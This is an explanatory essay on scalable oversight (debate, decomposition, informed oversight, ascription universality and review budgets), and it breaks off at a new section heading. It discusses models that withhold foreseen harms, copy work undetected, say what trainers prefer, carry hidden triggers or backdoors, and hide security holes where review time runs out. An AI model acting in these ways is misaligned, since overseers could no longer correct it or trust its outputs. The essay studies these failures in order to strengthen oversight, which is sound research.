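# Does an Overseer Need to Know Everything the Model Knows? Debate, Decomposition and the Limits of Scalable Oversight

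## The problem of overseeing a model that knows more than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Researchers disagree about how much the supervisor has to know. Some hold that supervision is safe only if the supervisor, with help, can learn everything relevant that the model knows. Others think the supervisor can know much less, for example only enough to rule correctly on a single disputed step. Much of the research on both sides concerns decomposition and debate, two methods that use AI systems to help people judge the work of AI systems.

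The same difficulty arises when a layperson hires an expert. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a physicist who is paid to answer questions. If the pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. One question from the team's experiments was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. But a careless physicist could reply that the bubble takes up room, so the level must fall when the air escapes. Many laypeople would find that just as convincing, and the physicist would earn the same fee.

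Developers set up a similar arrangement when they train a model on human ratings. People compare or rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to raise the predicted ratings, which are called the reward. The overseer is the person or system, with whatever help it has, that evaluates the outputs and supplies the training signal. Irving and Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a model trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best, so it can mislead them without intending to. Barnes and colleagues cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulation that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that the evaluator saw. They expected human ratings to work well enough for the models of 2019 but to fail for a model with superhuman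 knowledge of physics.

Raters also fall short outside physics. Irving and Askell give the example of medical malpractice, where deciding whether an injury qualifies can depend on details of both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that improves the report.

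Some definitions of scalable oversight stress a shortage of human time, and others a shortage of human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites one of each. Amodei et al. (2016) described the problem as how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman et al. (2022) wrote of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The overseer does not have to be human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as the study of how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones.

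### What it means for a model to "know" something

The claim that a model knows more than its overseer needs a testable definition of "knows", and there are at least three candidates. A model might know a fact in the sense that it answers correctly when asked about it, or that it acts as if the fact were true. Or its internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, might contain the information, so that a researcher with suitable tools could extract it.

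Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on whether we judge by its answers, its actions or its internal state. For example, a model that plans delivery routes might tell a dispatcher that a certain bridge is open, yet plan every route to avoid it. The model knows that the bridge has closed if we judge by its routes, but not if we judge by its answers. A researcher who trained a small classifier on the model's internal state might find a signal that tracks the closure, even before the model had planned any routes.

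The internal test is too broad on its own. A photograph of a chess position contains the information about which move wins, since the move follows from the position, but nobody would say the photograph knows it. A sensible restriction is to count only information that the model uses. Latent knowledge is then information that a model uses internally but does not report. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, defines it more loosely as information that the AI has learned but might not express unless someone prompts it correctly. If the model only needs the right prompt, better questions will bring the knowledge out. A model that routes around the bridge and keeps denying the closure is a harder problem, because the overseer may never find out by asking.

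### Three standards for an overseer

Suppose a city's water utility asks a model for a plan to cut costs. The model proposes a cheaper disinfectant and sets out the savings. It has also worked out from the city's pipe records that the new chemical will dissolve the protective scale inside old lead pipes and put lead into the tap water of several districts, but the proposal leaves this out. Another plan, to run the pumps at night, would save less money but would not have this side effect.

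The full-knowledge requirement, the most demanding one could set here, is that the overseer, with help, must be able to learn anything the model knows that bears on its outputs. That includes the lead, the source of the savings estimate, the plans the model considered and dropped, and what it expects the river to do next spring. Nobody has to read all of this, but all of it must be available to the overseer. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind the physicist example, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an alignment technique should extract everything the model knows, or else create "an overseer that knows all the things the model knows". Paul Christiano, her co-author, has tried to define this idea precisely, calling it ascription universality.

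The relevant-knowledge standard is weaker, requiring only that the overseer can learn whatever bears on the decision. The utility has to find out about the lead, because the lead would change its choice, but it can do without the model's views on the river. Michael similarly describes the aim of debate as getting the debaters to bring up the best relevant arguments, the ones that help a person decide which answer to prefer. But an overseer who has never heard of the lead problem has no particular reason to ask about pipes, so something other than the overseer's curiosity has to pick out the facts that matter.

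The ranking standard is weaker still. It requires the overseer only to put the model's outputs in the right order. The overseer succeeds if it scores the pump plan above the disinfectant plan, even if it never learns about lead. It might, for example, mark down the disinfectant plan because the model answered evasively about the plan's effects on the pipes. Judges in experiments by Barnes and colleagues had a similar task. One expert defended the correct answer to a physics question, another defended a clearly worse one, and the judge had to pick the correct answer.

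A ranking is only relative. If both plans put lead in the water, the overseer can rank them correctly and the utility still ends up with a harmful plan. Training might correct this over many rounds if less harmful plans are consistently ranked higher, but Michael noted in 2024 that researchers had done too little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that moves a model in the right direction. An overseer can also rank plans correctly by luck. One who dislikes all new chemicals would rank these two plans correctly and get the next pair wrong, and training would steer the model towards outputs that fit that prejudice. The ranking is useful only if it stays correct on the outputs the model learns to produce, including those it learns to produce because the overseer mistakenly prefers them.

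An overseer that meets the full-knowledge requirement can also get the facts that bear on a particular decision, provided it can tell which facts to ask for. If it has those facts and weighs them well, it will rank the outputs correctly. Neither inference works in reverse. The utility can learn about the lead and still be ignorant of much else the model knows, and it can reject the disinfectant without learning about the lead. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer that cannot manage the hardest task could do the easier ones reliably over a long course of training and against a very capable model.

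### Decomposition and debate

Decomposition splits a hard question into subquestions, and splits those again, until a person can answer each one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such proposals as turning a hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that people can supervise and recombine. For the water utility, "Is this plan safe?" might become one question about what the disinfectant does to lead and another about which streets still have lead pipes.

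In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that the models take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one model defended the disinfectant, its opponent could win by bringing up the pipes.

### Why the overseer's time matters

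Both methods have to limit how much human work they require. People are slow and expensive compared with computers, as Irving and Askell observed, and training requires many judgements. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to decide which laws a company has broken, given hundreds of pages of records. The model answers yes or no for each law, and to check those answers directly, an expert would have to read the records closely to produce one training label. If this took a working day and training needed ten thousand labels, the reading alone would occupy one expert for about forty years. An oversight method that needs a thorough human investigation of every output is therefore no use for training, however accurate it is.

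Software companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and human review has become a new bottleneck at the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which would help human reviewers but leave most of those bugs for someone else to find.

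Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that got at least one human review stayed at about 80%. Less careful review would explain the drop in comments, but so would cleaner or more verbose code. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer used a scalable oversight protocol in production.

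Mathematics now faces both shortages at once. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem counts as known only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that they have strictly limited attention for doing so. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has a much higher opinion of the results and expects some of their ideas to have practical value eventually, but he too writes that mathematicians have yet to understand them.

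Mathematics is also the field where a machine can do the most checking. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a proof that a computer can verify step by step. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and no person had to read them to be sure that the steps were valid. But an expert did have to check that the formal statements meant what mathematicians had intended to ask. Those statements came to only 55.6 kilobytes, nearly four hundred times less than the proofs, but they contained 218 purpose-built definitions that the mathematical community had not vetted. Four weeks after publication, experts were still arguing over whether one of the ten meant what it was supposed to mean. A plan for a water utility, or a finding that a company has broken the law, comes with no machine-checkable proof, so the overseer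 has to judge both the reasoning and whether it answers the intended question.

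## The case for matching everything the model knows

The main argument for the full-knowledge requirement concerns harm that a model foresees and does not mention. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) first sets aside damage caused by a model's misjgment, which is a different problem. In the case that worries Barnes and Christiano, the model knows what a dangerous action will lead to and knows that people would not like it. An overseer who knew everything the model knows would foresee the same result and could give the action a low rating. Training would then teach the model not to propose such actions. The overseer at the water utility, for instance, would know about the lead when it rated the disinfectant plan.

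Barnes and Christiano describe the goal as models that "honestly tell us everything they know". They admit that this is vague and offer a narrower version, in which a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also tell people about those consequences. This version wouldn't require the model to disclose the lead, because the model recommends the disinfectant for being cheap, and the lead is a side effect that plays no part in the recommendation. So the argument needs something closer to the broad version, in which the overseer can also learn about consequences that the model foresees but gives no weight.

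Even the wide version does nothing about harm that the model fails to foresee. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such harm a mistake rather than misalignment. If a model designs a destructive new chemical compound and nobody, including the model, suspects the danger, an overseer who shares all the model's knowledge will approve it. But the researchers count a model as knowing the reason for an output if a researcher could predict that reason from its internal state, even when the model cannot put it into words. In this broad sense, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group would know about its bias. A model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral would be making a mistake if nobody had told it about the funeral.

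The argument also shows only that full knowledge would be enough, not that an overseer needs it. To establish the need, one would have to show that harm might lie in any part of what the overseer does not know. Christiano's earlier work on informed oversight gives some reasons to think it might.

### Informed oversight

*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, states the problem formally. An agent produces an action y, and the overseer gives it a reward R(y). The overseer wants the agent to maximise U(y), the real value of the action, as well as it can. Rewarding the agent with R(y) achieves this if R(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors. If the agent cannot tell which actions the overseer will overrate, its best way to get a high reward is to choose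 a good action.

An overseer smarter than the agent can still lack a fact that the agent has. In Christiano's example, an agent is asked to write something original but copies from a book. The overseer may be the better writer and critic, but it has not read that book and cannot search every book. Suppose it would give 8 points to a good original story and none to a story it knew was copied. It mistakes the copy for original work and gives it 8 points, and the agent can predict this error exactly because it knows where the text came from.

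The overseer could penalize whatever it does not understand and require the agent to explain each action. Christiano doubted that this would be enough, because nobody had a good argument that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer would lead it to choose good actions. The overseer also has trouble knowing which gaps in its understanding matter. In computer security, watching the bits that cross an interface reveals almost nothing, and a stream that looks innocuous can do a great deal of damage. Christiano wrote that even a mundane gap could hide an attack. This is the main reason to ask that the overseer know everything the agent knows about an action, not only the parts that look important. The argument is strongest for an agent that deliberately looks for gaps, since most gaps might be harmless with a model that has no such tendency.

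### Inaccessible information

An overseer may be unable to get some of what a model knows, even by asking the right questions. In 2020 Christiano called this "inaccessible information". He counts information as accessible if people can check it, even once during training, or if a model that has learned to report checkable things will also report it correctly. For example, people can compare a model's predictions of what a woman named Alice will say next with what she says, and a model that has learned to predict the next day might also be right about the next month. But to predict Alice well, the model probably has to represent what she is thinking, and nobody can check a statement about that.

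To illustrate the problem, *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there train a neural network on a few hundred days of recorded planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. The network may well contain something equivalent to the law of gravity, but it outputs only positions, so its users are no closer to understanding why the planets move as they do.

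The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts too. The model could do well by translating its representation of those thoughts into words, or by working out which answer its trainers would like best, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both policies give the same answer when people can check it, and the instrumental policy scores at least as well when they can't. The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to learn how to put Alice's thoughts into words. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge later studied how to get the honest translation instead.

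Hidden harm was not Christiano's only reason for wanting access to this information. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, using metrics that are easy to check. The company would sacrifice whatever it could not measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. People who could use AI only to pursue checkable goals would be in a similar position, and they might be outcompeted by AI systems that used all their knowledge to pursue other goals. Christiano thinks people are at a disadvantage because they need one particular kind of information, about whether their lives will really go well, while a dangerous system can pursue any long-term goal for which it can use what it knows.

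### Google DeepMind's target

Google DeepMind has adopted a version of this idea as a research target, which it calls amplified oversight. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), the company's main team on existential risk from AI writes that it wants to get as close as possible to the supervision a person would give if they fully understood every reason for the AI system's output. The target covers systems with a very broad range of superhuman abilities, but only one situation at a time. It does not necessarily include supervising large numbers of situations, as monitoring a deployed system would require.

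In 2025 the company's researchers restated the principle behind the target. They wrote that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse it. For a single output, the human's feedback should be as good as if they understood all the reasons for the output and could reflect on it without limit. Correct judgment matters as well as knowledge because a person can know every relevant fact about a water treatment plan and still weigh them badly.

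The company also uses looser wordings. For a general audience, Google DeepMind (2025) describes amplified oversight as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, which is close to the ranking standard. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, from the company's team on AI assistance for human raters, write about using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee AI systems, and almost any improvement in that ability would count as progress.

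Even the strict wording is about feedback, not knowledge, so a human who happened to give the same ratings as a fully informed human would meet the target, however little that human understood. In the discussion below *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the team wrote that a main purpose of debate is to oversee claims well without giving the judge an understanding of them. The researcher thought that debate could scale without limit only under a universality assumption, which implies, among other things, that no concept is permanently beyond the judge. The researcher added that it would not be very worrying if the assumption failed, because the team would try to keep the gap between debaters and judge small.

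The team also warned that even perfect oversight might not be enough, since a trained model might behave in new situations in ways the overseer would never have approved. For example, training might happen to produce a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, and then turns on its users. The model need not have any belief about turning on anyone before then, so an overseer who knew everything it knew during training would find nothing to penalise.

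### Ascribing beliefs to a model

These targets are too imprecise for researchers to prove that an oversight method meets them. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposed a more precise but still preliminary target called ascription universality. An overseer meets it if its stated beliefs are at least as well informed as any beliefs someone could reasonably ascribe to the model.

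Christiano calls the overseer A and the computation it has to match C. He treats A as a system that answers questions, so we find out what it believes by asking it. People can use only what an overseer reports, so it makes sense to give A no credit for knowledge it doesn't report. Asking would not work as a general test of belief, since it fails for anyone who speaks another language or answers dishonestly.

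The rule for C is broader, because C may answer no questions or answer them falsely. Christiano therefore counts every belief that some reasonable method would ascribe to it. One method is to assume that C is trying to achieve something and ask what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. From a chess program's moves, someone might infer that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one move's worth of time). Another method is to ask how C's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then it knows in some sense that the number is prime. One can also apply these methods to a single part of C, or to its behaviour in only one of two languages.

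Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had argued that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, made the same objection about beliefs. A chess program that loses its queen might have overlooked the threat, or it might be trying to lose. The moves fit both accounts, so the interpreter supplies the beliefs instead of discovering them. Christiano's definition does not require anyone to pick the right account, because A has to match the beliefs on every reasonable one. Fanciful accounts do not make A's task harder. Someone could claim that a program that adds numbers has a belief about which operations please God, but that would give nobody a reason to trust the program over A. Christiano thinks C is hard to match because of the work it does that makes its beliefs accurate.

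Armstrong's objection still partly applies to the word "reasonable", for which Christiano has no exact definition. Christiano's guiding principle is that the method for attributing knowledge to a model must not itself do the hard work of finding the answer. For example, if a program answers yes to every question, nobody should credit it with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

It is also hard to decide what counts as C. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagines an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Someone records its answer to every possible input and replaces the system with a lookup table of those answers. The table gives the same deceptive answers without any scheming, so a person who examined only the table would find no hidden beliefs in it. Training could have a similar effect without producing a literal table, for example when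 a powerful system creates a simpler system to stand in for it.

Hubinger's remedy is to count the beliefs of whatever process produced the system. Christiano agreed that this was the right place to look, since an overseer could easily match the table itself and would have trouble only with the process that filled it in. The remedy is simple to add to the definition but makes it hard to satisfy in practice. Even perfect tools for reading a finished model's internal state might not be enough, because the overseer would also need to see into the training process.

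### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano also had to define what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another. Requiring the better informed set to give a more accurate estimate of every quantity would not work. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient smokes will give a higher probability of lung cancer than a doctor who doesn't know. If the patient does not have cancer, the better informed doctor's estimate was further from the truth.

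Christiano's definition uses the judgement of an outside observer instead. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for those of A, and E₂ for those ascribed to C. From this observer's point of view, A's beliefs epistemically dominate C's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ stands for whatever the observer has learned about the two sets of beliefs. It is nice if it is simple to define and, roughly speaking, concerns only finitely many of their estimates, a restriction meant to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, having learned Φ, expects A's estimate of X to be. When the two are always equal, the observer takes A's word for everything, whatever the observer hears about C.

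In the water utility example, let X be 1 if the disinfectant plan is safe and 0 if it is not, so an estimate of X is a probability that the plan is safe. A's estimate is 0.9, and the model's, by some reasonable method of ascription, is 0.2. An observer learns both numbers. The right side of the equation is A's estimate, 0.9, so the observer's estimate on the left side has to be 0.9 too. That could be sensible if, for example, A has read the same pipe records as the model and also knows that the city has since replaced its lead pipes. But if A has never seen the records, the observer ought to suspect that the model's estimate reflects something A doesn't know, and might drop to 0.6. The two sides then differ, and A does not dominate the model.

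If A dominated the model, A would also solve the problem of informed oversight. Suppose A rates each action a by its own estimate of the action's real value, E₁[U(a)], and the model chooses a₁ over a₂ because A rates a₁ higher. Let X be U(a₁) − U(a₂). A's estimate of X is positive, so by the equation the observer's estimate is also positive, even if the observer learns that the model privately considers a₂ better. The observer therefore expects the model's choice to be the better one. This assumes that the model always picks the action with the higher rating, which training does not guarantee.

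No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the overseer, written A[C], vary with the computation C that it oversees. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C, so a more complex computation might need a longer debate. In the practical case, A[C] also uses C as a hint. Debaters might share the weights and internal activations of the network they oversee throughout its training. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

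An overseer would be impractical to run if its budget grew too quickly relative to the model's, so Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He hopes for results in which an overseer with a budget of kn dominates a similar system with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, a model that used a million steps would need an overseer that used three million, compared with a trillion if the overseer's budget had to grow as n².

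### What the observer's trust is worth

The definition is subjective because it concerns what an observer expects, and it does not guarantee that A really is better informed. To show what meeting it would achieve, Christiano imagines a model that proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. If the backdoor will work, A[C] will know about it. More exactly, once the observer has heard A's assessment of the design, learning that the model is plotting something gives the observer no further reason to expect harm.

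The model could still succeed by luck, for instance if it relied on an assumption that A considered silly but that turned out to be true. By design, the definition does not require A to match lucky guesses. For example, nobody knows whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anyone could take a minute to write one program that answers yes and another that answers no. One of the two is right, but no observer has a reason to trust either. Two programs can even give identical answers but differ in how hard they are to dominate, because one worked out its answers and the other guessed.

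Christiano thinks this is good enough. People worry about advanced AI because they see reasons to expect harm, and dominance would remove those reasons. But a person who seems safe only to an ignorant observer may not be safe, so a lot depends on what the observer knows.

### What the overseer would have to match

The overseer, A, can ignore a trick that C uses if the observer doesn't trust it, but the observer can have grounds to trust a trick that nobody understands. Christiano gives an example in *Towards formalizing universality*. A program takes a set of labelled photographs, searches through simple rules until it finds one that predicts the labels, and applies this rule to a new photograph. Perhaps nobody can explain why the rule works, but its record gives the observer grounds to trust it. The observer then also has grounds to trust what the rule implies about the new photograph, such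 as that it contains a certain curve typical of dogs, so A has to know about the curve.

Some rules found by search would be easy for an overseer to match. A rule might derive its predictions from readable premises, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with access to the training data could see that the premises predict the data well, conclude by Bayes' theorem that they are probably true, and follow the deductions itself.

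A physics simulation would be harder. Suppose the search finds a program that tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. If the simulation is accurate, someone could attribute many beliefs about Alice and Bob to it. But its variables represent only atoms, not people. The overseer would have to find what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which relates patterns of atoms to people and their actions. The overseer could test each candidate by how many known facts about the room it explained. Christiano hopes that finding the right one would not take much more searching than finding the physics did.

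His hardest example is a program that reasons in a way alien to people. It predicts something like whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each row, together with the column of the same number, corresponds to a statement about the world that is either true or false. Row 0 corresponds to the statement that the market will rise. The entry in row i and column j corresponds to the probability that statements i and j are both true, so an entry on the diagonal is the probability of one statement. None of this interpretation is written in the program. The program searches among matrices that meet certain constraints for the one with the largest determinant, a single number computed from all the entries, and outputs the entry in row 0 and column 0.

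The constraints are conditions the entries would have to satisfy if they really were such probabilities. If statements i and j together imply statement k, then the entry for i and j cannot exceed the entry for i and k. If statement i is certain, the entry for i and j must equal the entry for j alone. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, because the average square of any weighted sum of the statements' values (1 for true, 0 for false) cannot be negative.

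A small example shows how this can produce sensible predictions. Let row 1 correspond to a statement that is certainly true, so that its diagonal entry is 1. The other three entries then all equal p, the probability that the market will rise, and the determinant is p × 1 − p × p, or p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, so the program outputs 50% when it has no other information. Now add a row for a statement that would guarantee a rise, such as that a surprise cut in interest rates is coming, and let its probability be q. The determinant is now q(1 − p)(p − q). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is one third, which makes q one third and p two thirds. The prediction has risen to 67%, although no step in the calculation looks like an argument about interest rates.

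Christiano's overseer would not have the row labels that this small case provided. If the program has predicted the market well for years, an observer has some reason to think the rest of the matrix is also accurate, including the entry for the surprise cut. So A has to work out which row represents the cut and whether to trust it. Mathematicians can argue that the beliefs in such matrices should tend to be accurate, but Christiano does not think the overseer can count on having such an argument. Finding it might be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer. He also suspects that many methods work without there being a clean argument for why they do.

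The overseer would have to learn from the program's success instead. It might treat the good predictions as an unexplained fact about the program, or it might suppose that matrices with large determinants, given the right labels, tend to describe the true state of the world. The second hypothesis explains both why the constraints match known facts and why the predictions come true, so a careful Bayesian might prefer it and come to trust the other entries as well. Christiano calls this speculative, and he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers such a case.

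He was less worried about models that invent new ways of reasoning and adopt them with little testing. If a process f designs a process g, people have reason to trust g only because f had good reasons to expect g to work. An overseer that matches f will learn those reasons and can use them to match g.

### Does the overseer have to take the model apart?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often questioned Christiano about his proposals, asked whether this amounts to reverse-engineering the model. Training changes a model through many small adjustments, so an overseer that understands everything the model is doing at every stage is in effect programming it by hand. Dai doubted that such a method could compete with ordinary machine learning, which doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting model.

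Christiano replied that the overseer needs to understand what facts the model "knows", which is narrower than understanding everything it is doing. His example was linear regression, which fits a line or a weighted sum to data. He said it probably knows nothing that its user does not, but running it is a lot easier than designing a linear model by hand.

Alex Zhu had raised a related doubt about Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who reached many of his results by intuition. Zhu saw no reason why people who broke questions down in words should be able to reproduce such intuitions. Christiano answered that an overseer may rely on an intuition because it works. If its answers have held up whenever someone checked them, the overseer can trust the next one. The overseer needs to do more only if the intuition reflects more facts about the world than its record can confirm. In the worst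 case, the process behind the intuition gives true answers to win people's trust and exploit it later. To dominate such a process, the overseer would have to know about this plan.

These replies make the task smaller, but it is hard to tell by how much. Linear regression is about the easiest case. With the matrix program, the overseer has to work out what the rows mean before it can learn even one hidden fact, and that already requires reverse-engineering much of the program.

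### Whose viewpoint counts

The reliance on an observer adds another difficulty. A has to know every fact that the observer knows, because the observer takes A's word for everything. For example, a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

A reader of *Towards formalizing universality* suggested a weaker condition. The observer need not adopt A's estimate of a quantity, but after hearing it, learning more about A's and the model's beliefs should not change the observer's own estimate. Christiano found an abstract counterexample. In a concrete version, a city has two wells, and A and the model both know that the arsenic level is 2 micrograms per litre in one and 10 in the other. Only the observer knows that the city will draw its water from the second. A does not know which well the city will use, so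 it estimates 6 for the city's water. When the observer learns what A believes about each well, the observer changes their own estimate to 10. A therefore fails the weaker condition too, even though it knows everything the model knows.

In practice, this limits what anyone could conclude. Engineers at Google might establish, from their own point of view, that an AI system serves its users well, but users with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano did not find this alarming, because the same is true of any product the engineers build. He was less comfortable with restricting the people inside an overseer. He wanted to limit what they read because he expected people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs. But people who see only a small range of inputs cannot use everything they know, so an unrestricted observer would not consider them universal. To call the overseer universal,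 one would have to judge it from a less informed point of view.

A reader asked Christiano why anyone should trust a less informed view over their own. He replied with an example in which someone convinces you that an AI system would look safe to you if you did not know much chemistry. He thought you should be pretty happy with that, although the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist would see coming. He also thought that a better definition would never lead to such a roundabout conclusion.

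### Christiano's own doubts

Christiano divided the problem of building a universal overseer into two questions. The first is whether a method would be universal if its AI systems optimised perfectly, and the second is whether real training can come close enough to that ideal. For the first, he considered debates between perfect debaters and versions of HCH, an idealised tree of people who can each pass subquestions to further copies of the same person. The practical versions would train the debaters or assistants jointly with the model and let them refer to its training data, or would add tools for reading its internal state. Christiano did not think any of these practical versions was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism, even if the ideal ones were.

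By 2020, when he wrote about inaccessible information, Christiano doubted that either debate or amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of that model, could solve the alignment problem on its own. He expected that a model would eventually have some knowledge that neither method brought out. Later that year, he and Barnes reported that debate might not be able to judge even arguments made of steps a person could check, because a dishonest debater can often build such an argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

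## The case that the overseer can know less

An overseer's knowledge affects a model's training only through the rewards the overseer gives. Suppose two overseers score ten thousand plans for the water utility. One has read every pipe record and could defend each score, while the other relies on a few telling signs. If they give the same scores, training produces the same model. Often the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Adding five points to every plan's score would usually change nothing, because training pushes a model towards the outputs that score better than the rest.

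Critics of the full-knowledge requirement conclude that the ranking standard is enough, and that a judge that knows less than the model may meet it with help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger one's mathematics during training. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words because a critic that could write at length won almost every time.

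### Oversight as a matter of price

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that people who discuss scalable oversight dwell too much on actions so subtle that nobody could ever understand them. He considers it more central that a model takes too many actions for people to examine each one thoroughly, even though they could understand any one of them given enough time. For example, if a model fixed a bug in a large program, a reviewer could read the full record of its work, study the surrounding code and run more tests, and would eventually know whether the fix was sound or opened a security hole. Shlegeris sees the point of scalable oversight as getting a better judgement from the same amount of human time, or an equally good one from less.

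Suppose a company has 20,000 hours to review 200,000 changes, or six minutes each. A security hole that takes three hours to find will pass the ordinary review, although the company has enough time to find it in any one change it singles out. A tool that cut the three hours to five minutes would let reviewers find the hole in the ordinary review, even though they still wouldn't know most of what the model knows.

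Shlegeris thus drops the full-knowledge requirement and treats how much relevant knowledge the overseer can get as a matter of budget. He keeps a slightly stronger form of the ranking standard, in which the reviewer should understand the problem well enough to know how good the model's solution is, but need not know what the best solution would be. He accepts that some actions are too subtle to assess even with a project's entire budget. But he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people, and finds it implausible that one of these could do something dangerous that developers could not uncover with the whole budget. If larger models turn out to learn from fewer examples, developers might also be able to spend more on each judgement than they do today.

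However, a model in training can learn where the budget runs out. If the overseer always misses holes that take more than six minutes to find, its errors are predictable, which Christiano's condition for informed oversight rules out. The company could also thoroughly review one change in a hundred, picked at random. But if the model gains one point for each undetected hole, the penalty for a discovered one would have to exceed 99 points for hiding holes to lose points on average.

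### Understanding only the answers people rely on

Sam Bowman, who was working on debate with colleagues at New York University and Anthropic, set a stricter standard in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted people to rely on a model's answer only if a human judge had fully understood why it was correct. In his version of debate, the judge should put the odds at fifty-fifty if a debater's case has gaps, even if that debater has met every objection and been clearer throughout. Bowman was content to leave many questions unresolved, provided that the judge got the resolved ones right.

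Bowman also drops the full-knowledge requirement, but he keeps the relevant-knowledge standard for the answers people rely on. A correct ranking alone does not meet that standard, because the judge could have picked the right side on a hunch.

One listener asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong because they lacked the right theory. Bowman replied that the judge has to check the evidence and the logic, not just decide who did better, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. Such debates could be very long and expensive. They would also fail on any question whose simplest correct argument is too complex for a person, such as one that requires checking exponentially many cases. Another listener suspected that debaters would learn to hide their errors in the judges' blind spots. Bowman hoped that a small group of heavily trained judges could learn to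 avoid most fallacies, but said that "none of this works" if some flaws in human reasoning are too deep for training to fix.

The standard is also better suited to checking a finished model than to training one. Each debater's reward depends on the judge's confidence, so both get the same reward when the judge answers fifty-fifty. On questions that no judge can settle, training would therefore not reward true answers over false ones. Bowman saw debate mainly as a last resort for verifying that a system is safe, or that some other method of getting truthful answers works.

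### Correcting for what the evaluator got wrong

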